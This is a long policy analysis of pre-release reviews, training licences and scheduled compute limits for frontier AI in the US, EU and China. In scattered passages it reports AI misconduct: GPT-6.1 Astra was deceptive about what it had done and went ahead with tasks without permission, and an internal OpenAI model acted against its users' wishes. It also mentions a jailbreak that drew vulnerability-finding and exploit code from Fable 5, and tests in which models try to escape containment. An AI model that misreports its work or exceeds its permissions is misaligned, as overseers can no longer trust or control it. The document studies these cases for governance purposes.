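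Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed that a new body, funded mostly by industry, review models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported the plan on 14 July and described the body as a watchdog with the power to screen models. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would introduce that power later. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

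The new body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would define frontier models by their benchmark scores, not training computation, and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The rules could cover foreign and open-weights models too. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

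Hassabis applies the 30-day limit only to the voluntary stage. After that, a model must pass before release, and he doesn't specify what happens if the body runs late. The developer would presumably have to keep waiting, which would make his second stage stricter than Gottheimer's bill, even though Hassabis heads a company that his proposal would regulate.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would also make release conditional. It would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they meet the bill's obligations to a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

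### What the EU requires before release

The European Union's AI Act gives developers duties to meet before they put a general-purpose model on the European market, but it doesn't impose a waiting period. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation passing the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer must also evaluate it, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally by the day of release.

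None of these duties starts a review period, and the Commission does not approve models in advance. A developer that has finished its tests and paperwork can release the model the same day, even if the Commission has not read the paperwork. Testing may well delay a launch, but the developer decides how long it takes. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

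The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must undergo a conformity assessment of no fixed length before they can be sold. Providers usually carry out the assessment themselves.

### The position in December 2026

| | Who examines the model | Wait before release | Who can stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | None required; up to 30 days' voluntary access before partners receive it | Nobody, under this order | In force |
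| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA in effect, if it meets the deadline | Referred to House committees in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, at least every six months, for the largest developers | None | Secretary of Commerce | Referred to House committees in July; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No reviewer before release | None | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
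| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, periodically | None reported | A federal judge | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| Hassabis's proposal | Industry-funded standards body | Up to 30 days at first, later until it passes | The standards body, at the later stage | Proposal |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or private auditors | Until the review ends | The reviewer | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | The developer | None | European Commission | In force |

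Neither chamber has passed any of these bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and to the Intelligence Committee. The Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

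Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next versions of the bills may differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build their successors. None of the reported changes would add a review before release.

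## Delays governments have already imposed

In June 2026 the US government delayed two frontier models, one through an export-control order and the other through a request, although Congress has not mandated a waiting period. China has required a review before public launch since 2023. These cases are the most direct evidence of how such delays work for AI models, but much of the reporting on the US cases relies on unnamed officials and company insiders.

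### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

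Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two legal grounds, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Whether either covers access to a model over the internet is disputed, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

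Lutnick's stated reason for the restrictions was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report on his letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how those users would use the models. The restrictions applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report on the same letter carried by News Times (2026).

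Anthropic learned separately of the more specific concern, which was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review.

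A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic has confirmed the testing on the record, but that unnamed person is the only source for the approval. If the government did approve the model, it withdrew it days later, so a completed review did not protect the developer or its customers from a later order.

The best account of the following weeks is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though the company is an interested party. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. These results suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

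Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Researchers from CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this against CAISI's findings. De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

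The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, which is why some accounts say the restrictions lasted 18 days and others say 19. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

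While the models were offline, nobody outside the negotiations knew the conditions for restoring access. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use, who would decide and when. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

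### GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to two unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, and was prompted by the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

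On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default, saying the process kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. Altman went further in a memo to employees, reported by Quartz (2026), saying the government was approving access customer by customer. The initial list had about 20 partners.

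The unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that CAISI then tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The source also said the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" on 7 July. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

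De Mooy criticised this review for having no defined start, and its length depends on which start is used. The delay was 13 days counted from the start of the preview. Another unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June, which would make the government's involvement at least 27 days long. Under a 30-day limit, the first count would leave more than two weeks for further review, and the second three days at most. The government had also set no test for the model to pass and no rule for resolving disagreements among the officials involved. According to one of Axios's sources, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, which potentially gave each part a veto.

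The preview's effect on the model's safety is also unclear. IT Brief UK reported at the public launch that OpenAI had spent about 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip) on automated red-teaming, but OpenAI had already given that figure on 26 June, so the work was done before the preview. The company said human testing would continue during the preview and feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocking. It didn't identify any dangerous fault the extra time had allowed it to fix.

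### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements with a standard procedure by 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on 4 August, the day of their briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join the programme without being able to read the framework.

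The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News. De Mooy points out that the government also doesn't have to tell the public how it assesses models. In October, Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that the public still doesn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

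The argument for calling the order's voluntary procedure licensing is that a developer can't safely refuse to follow it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't comply. The Anthropic case showed how quickly the government could use those tools. Lutnick also sounded like a licensing official when he wrote, in a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

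The administration defends its order by saying that it rules out mandatory licensing and that companies choose to take part. OpenAI said it was doing the preview because it expected this to lead to wider release sooner. None of these cases involves a developer that declined the review and released its model anyway, which would test whether the review is voluntary in practice. For now, "licensing" describes the pressure on developers fairly well, but a real licence would also give them written conditions, a decision they could appeal and some assurance that they could keep selling the model.

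### China's registration before launch

China's rule is closer to a true waiting period because it applies to every company that offers a covered service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. Developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China are exempt, so a company can use a new model internally without registering it.

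The developer first tests its own service, then sends the results, along with documents on its training data and content controls, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the file and test the service themselves before passing the application to the national office. If that office is satisfied, the service receives a registration number and can launch. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can use a lighter provincial procedure.

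A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the review examines. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People then check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard built on this document took effect in November 2025.

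The 31 risks concern the content a model produces. They don't include the ability to break into computer systems, which was the main concern in both American cases, so a model could pass all these tests and still be a capable hacking tool.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 600 before the end of 2025. These figures cover services, many of them specialised, rather than frontier models. The regulator doesn't publish refusals or application dates, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate or an average wait.

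The measures set no deadline for the full review, and a company cannot release its service until it is approved. Chinese lawyers commonly estimate that the review takes three to six months. In 2024 an unnamed employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. The first approvals came about two weeks after the measures took effect, but regulators had already been dealing with those companies. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after unveiling it.

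### Length, predictability and safety benefit

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to public access | 19 days, after launch | 13 days from the start of the preview | Commonly three to six months, by lawyers' estimates |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None made public | None for the full review |
| Published standard to meet | None | None | Yes, mainly on content |
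| Known change to safeguards | New classifier | None attributed to the delay | Varies by service |

Both American delays were short compared with the time between models. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so if OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the preview extended the gap from 64 days to 77. But both delays ended through negotiations with companies that could send engineers to Washington immediately, and a smaller developer might have waited longer. The cases don't show how long compulsory reviews would take if several models needed one at the same time.

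Published criteria make a delay only partly predictable. A Chinese developer can look up the pass marks and run the tests before applying, but it can't know how officials will judge its answers or when they will finish. Anthropic and OpenAI had neither a standard nor a date. Their customers were even worse off, since they had no part in the talks and, in Anthropic's case, no warning before they lost access.

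Anthropic's classifier is the only safety improvement anyone has tied to a particular American delay. According to the company's own tests, it blocked a technique that gave attackers little they couldn't get from older models. Anthropic might have built it just as quickly with Fable 5 still online. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to find and fix vulnerabilities, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

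The delays may still have been useful. If CAISI found a serious fault in GPT-5.6 and OpenAI fixed it, both might have had good reason to keep quiet. The absence of a major attack after release wouldn't prove that the review worked, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with an unreviewed version. To provide better evidence, the government would need to record what testers found, when they found it and what the developer changed as a result, and publish at least a summary once the faults were fixed.

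## Licences before training

A release hold begins when training ends, when the developer already has a working model on its servers. Even before release, thieves could steal the model, employees could use it, and it could do damage during testing. A training gate makes the developer wait before training, while the developer can still improve its security or decide not to train the model.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that governments can't rely only on tests of finished models, because someone may steal a model before anyone knows what it can do. He cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign government takes level four or five. A release hold restricts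 only the developer, so a thief could still use a stolen model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. OpenAI had seen a model act against its users' wishes during long tasks inside the company. The company added a monitor that can pause a session, then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. A training licence could require a developer to have such a monitor in place before training begins.

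### From notification to permission

When Anderljung and colleagues raised the idea of licensing development as well as deployment, they warned that a government could overregulate or act too slowly. But some of the safety standards they suggest for frontier models would be hard to enforce through a deployment licence. These include assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next, since any jump has already happened by the time a developer applies to deploy the finished model.

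Belfield describes how a government could introduce a development licence in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case for the run, covering expected abilities, security and testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves. Eventually the regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Only this last step is a true waiting period, because until then the developer can go ahead whatever the assessors think. Belfield ties the progression to rising risk and sets no dates.

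Belfield would enforce the rules through access to chips. A frontier run needs a very large concentration of advanced chips, and governments could let only compliant developers accumulate that many. To find secret runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, though the test would not reveal what it was computing. The scheme assumes that progress keeps depending on computing power. Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres less important.

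### The gates in *Certified Safe*

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* describes the procedure in more detail. He bases it on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types, and notes that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024.

The regulator grants the first approval, the Training Authorization, only after verifying the firm's safety and security measures. During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for the finished model in a "Certification Basis". Salvador also recommends estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) to see how predictable its progress is.

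The second gate comes after training. The firm runs the experiments it planned for each item, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list. A model that passes receives a deployment card with the conditions for deploying it legally and instructions for keeping it safe and secure afterwards. A firm could therefore wait twice for one model, and the second wait would depend on how long the experiments take.

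Salvador thinks approval regulation is promising for frontier AI because few companies can afford to build such models and they all follow roughly the same steps, which match the gates well. However, he doesn't think a regulator could run the scheme yet. The regulator would need a complete list of requirements for a safe deployment and reliable experiments to test each one, and he counts both among the main unsolved problems. He also worries that firms would evade the second gate by using unapproved models internally, that a computing threshold would cover harmless models, and that the paperwork would slow American innovation. The aviation comparison is weakest on the experiments, because engineers know what load a wing has to bear but nobody has an equivalent figure for a model's honesty.

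### A pause until the regulator is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) would stop development before creating the regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

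The bill combines that permanent ban with a temporary pause on all "advanced AI development". According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), the pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The summary gives no date for either. As a rough comparison, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. On that timetable, developers would wait about two and a half years.

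A developer could do nothing to shorten the pause, because no agency would exist yet to receive evidence that its model was safe. But senators could lengthen it by refusing to confirm the agency's head, and a president could shorten it by having the agency issue thin rules quickly. The penalties would be far harder to treat as a business cost than a daily fine. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

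The permanent ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This could include models already on sale, depending on which tasks counted.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, as Gupta summarises it in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, developers would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model, and could not train or deploy more capable ones without meeting matching safety standards. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They disagree mainly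 about whether anyone could write a standard that would make further training safe.

### Gates the companies have set themselves

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI would like the documentation to be a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

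*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for the run writes the case, which covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The senior leaders who review the result include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. A newly discovered weakness that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

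OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full set would be "miles ahead" of current practice, though perhaps still not enough.

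The reviewers and the dissenter all work for the company that wants the run. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety-case programme, say that their dismissals from OpenAI left former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are parties to a dispute, and their letter doesn't prove that the reviews fail. But a dissent report is worth little if its author fears for their job, and an outside regulator's staff wouldn't depend on the company for theirs.

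Anthropic voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic alone will decide whether that progress is enough. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision to postpone.

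### What a reviewer can know before the model exists

Before training, a reviewer can learn much more about the developer than about the model. The developer's security, containment and stopping rules already exist, so the reviewer can test them. To assess the model, the reviewer has to rely on forecasts, small experiments and the behaviour of earlier models.

| Evidence | How a reviewer could check it before training | What would remain uncertain |
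|---|---|---|
| Security of the model's parameters | Hire experts to try to steal an existing model | Whether a foreign government would do better |
| Containment during testing | Have the strongest existing model try to escape | Whether a stronger model could |
| Stopping rules | Stage an alarm and time the response | Whether managers would halt an expensive run |
| Forecast of abilities | Compare the developer's past forecasts with results | Abilities that appear suddenly |
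| Predecessor's test results | Repeat the tests | Whether the new model will behave the same way |

Forecasts of a model's abilities are least reliable for those that matter most. *Certified Safe* points out that some abilities, such as solving difficult mathematics problems, have appeared in unpredictable jumps. A developer with an excellent record of predicting average performance could still fail to predict a dangerous skill.

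A predecessor's test results can also mislead. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A reviewer who had approved its training based on GPT-6 Astra's results would have been too optimistic.

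Smaller runs offer more direct evidence. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to test safeguards and "gather more evidence of alignment". Studying smaller runs is probably the closest a reviewer can come to testing a model that doesn't exist yet. But a small run can't rule out behaviour that emerges only at a larger scale, and that behaviour is the reason to worry about the large run.

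A reviewer deciding on a training licence is therefore better placed to judge whether a developer can handle an unpleasant surprise than to predict one. The reviewer could inspect the developer first, then approve the run only up to a checkpoint. If the developer forecast that its model would complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and the model completed 70%, the permission would lapse until the reviewer had looked again. This would keep the initial wait fairly short and postpone questions about the model until there was something to test. A law could also raise the permitted training size on a schedule, which would make the steps between generations smaller and each model's results a better guide to its successor.

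### When a new run begins

Belfield assumed that a few companies would each do a frontier training run once or twice a year. Requiring a licence before each run suits that pattern well if a run is a single, months-long event with a clear first day. Developers now do much of their work after training the base model, through repeated reinforcement learning on it. OpenAI hopes to produce further GPT-6 models by doing more reinforcement learning on the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A law that applied only to training new base models would not cover any of this later training.

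OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid the problem by requiring documentation to continue a run as well as to start one. A statute would still have to define a frontier run. Suppose it requires permission for any run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then does five rounds of reinforcement learning with 10²⁵ each. None of these runs needs permission, although together they use 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Counting all the computation used to train a model and its ancestors would close this gap, but once a family of models had passed the threshold, every later adjustment, however small, would need approval.

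According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The main measure, combined with other tests, would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction.

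Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. Reinforcement learning often produces those gains, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

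Licensing the developer may work better than licensing each training run. The company would have to maintain its security, containment and monitoring at all times, report its runs, and stop when a test result exceeded an agreed limit. The regulator would then need to define a "new" run only for the few cases that required separate permission.

### Whether licences protect the largest firms

Established companies can benefit from a licence that keeps competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds, arguing that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei doesn't say how to keep its officials honest. The first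 worry has some basis, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and a licensing agency might well adopt its standards.

Belfield replies that a high computing threshold exempts small companies. Companies above it spend so much on training that compliance would add only a small fraction to the cost, and they already plan and check their runs carefully. Governments could also raise the threshold over time so that it continued to cover only the largest models.

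This answers the objection for a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, but less well for one trying to reach the frontier. If an application cost $20 million in staff and testing, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 20% to that of a $100 million run that reached the threshold through cheaper methods. The newcomer would also have to prepare its first application, while its competitors could reuse most of their last one. The delay may matter more than the expense. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

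Belfield's plan to control access to chips would make a refusal even more damaging, since a company without a licence couldn't get enough chips to compete. A government could reduce incumbents' advantage by publishing its criteria, giving every applicant the same deadline and paying for first-time applicants' tests. It couldn't remove the advantage completely without lowering the safety standard for newcomers, whose models could be just as dangerous.

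## Fixed calendars and minimum model ages

A training licence depends on a reviewer's judgement of the developer, but some proposals rely on dates instead. They would bar a developer from training a larger model before a certain day, or from using a model for certain work until it reaches a certain age. The economist Samuel Hammond argues that human delays used to leave natural gaps between models, which gave researchers time to study each one and other organisations time to strengthen their defences. In a comment reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he suggests creating artificial "buffers" before automated research closes those gaps.

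### A scheduled limit on training size

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan published as a blog post, would put every frontier developer on one schedule. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

1. Each developer files a plan that predicts how its model will behave and lists the problems that would make it halt the run.
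2. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and developers may begin. It could measure size in parameters or in arithmetic operations.
3. The regulator treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together. It takes later ones in order of submission.
4. Over the next six months it tests the models, perhaps keeping some tests secret. Competitors and other outsiders may get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour.
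5. On 31 December it approves for sale the models that behaved as predicted and showed no sign of misalignment or deception. If none passes, the next increase waits until one does.
6. Alignment researchers study the approved models for a year and design new tests.
7. Developers may train models of the size allowed two or three generations earlier without any oversight.

The regulator would not control how people used an approved model, and the author suggests barring it from judging a model's politics. Developers would comply mainly to keep access to the American market. The author prefers regular increases to a pause, partly because unused computing power accumulates during a pause. A developer with a new algorithm could then apply it at a far larger scale all at once.

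The plan doesn't make clear whether a generation takes one year or two. If the regulator raises the limit every January, developers start training larger models the day after it approves the previous ones, and the year of study overlaps with the next generation's training and review. One commenter read the plan this way. But the author also wants to prevent larger runs until researchers have had time to study models of the current size and build tests from that work. That would require the year of study to end before the next increase, making a generation two years long. The two-year reading fits the plan's purpose better, although the author lists the pace of the calendar as an open question.

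The difference matters most to a developer whose model the regulator wrongly refuses. The author argues that the worst case is a delay, because a refused model becomes exempt from oversight after two generations, which would take about two years on one reading and four on the other. However, if the regulator refused every model of a given size, it would never raise the limit, and models of that size would never become old enough to be exempt. A commenter expects such an indefinite pause as models approach superintelligence, because every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous.

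The six months for training may also be too short. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and it expected developers to reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run that began on 1 January would miss the June deadline, so the developer would have to use more chips at once or train a smaller model.

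### Why a shared release date reduces the rush

Developers hurry because the first to release a model wins customers who may stay. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, represents this as a contest between two firms. A firm that releases its model at time *t* earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

The first factor shrinks with time, at a discount rate *r*, because money is worth less the longer a firm waits for it. The second is the model's value to customers, which grows as the firm improves its quality, *q*. The last is the firm's market share, which is more than half if it releases first and half if both firms release together. If the first firm gets 70%, releasing a day before a competitor instead of on the same day raises a firm's share from 50% to 70%, while losing a day's work barely affects quality. Each firm therefore has a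 reason to release slightly before the other, and both release too soon.

Under a uniform waiting period, firms would still race, but to submit a model rather than to release it. Qi also claims that firms would submit earlier by the full length of the delay. Since Qi assumes they freeze the model on submission, customers would then get a worse model on the same date as before. The claim about earlier submission does not seem to follow from the formula. If every firm must wait 90 days after submitting, every firm's earnings shrink by the same factor, and the best day to submit does not change.

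A shared release date changes the market-share term instead. Under *Rolling Thresholds*, a model that arrives in February and one that arrives in June both go on sale on 31 December, so arriving first wins no customers. Developers can use the spare months to improve and test their models. Reviewing the models together also lets a firm point out faults in a competitor's model that the firm has already fixed in its own. The firm would have a good motive to look hard for these faults, though also some motive to exaggerate them.

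Some pressure remains, because a model that arrives on 1 July joins the queue behind the whole batch. The plan restricts only sales, so a developer that finishes a model in February can use it internally for ten months before the public gets it, perhaps to help design the next one.

A commenter asked why everyone had to start together. The regulator could raise the limit a little every week or month and give each model the same fixed period for training and evaluation. The commenter thought the fixed period itself removes the reason to rush. If the limit tripled every year, the monthly increase would be just under 10%.

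The author replied that smaller steps could make the tests more reliable. But developers would want to train quickly so that they could launch before a slightly larger model made theirs look outdated, and the regulator would lose the side-by-side comparison. Whether developers would rush again depends on when the fixed period starts. They gain nothing by finishing early if every model comes out exactly 12 months after its training begins, but they can release sooner by finishing early if the model comes out six months after submission.

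### A minimum age for models used in AI research

A fixed calendar delays a model's sale but lets its developer use it in the meantime. AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite, a rule under which only models "trained at least 9 months ago" could conduct or assist AI research and development. A developer could sell a new model immediately and use it for its own accounting, but not to build the model's successor.

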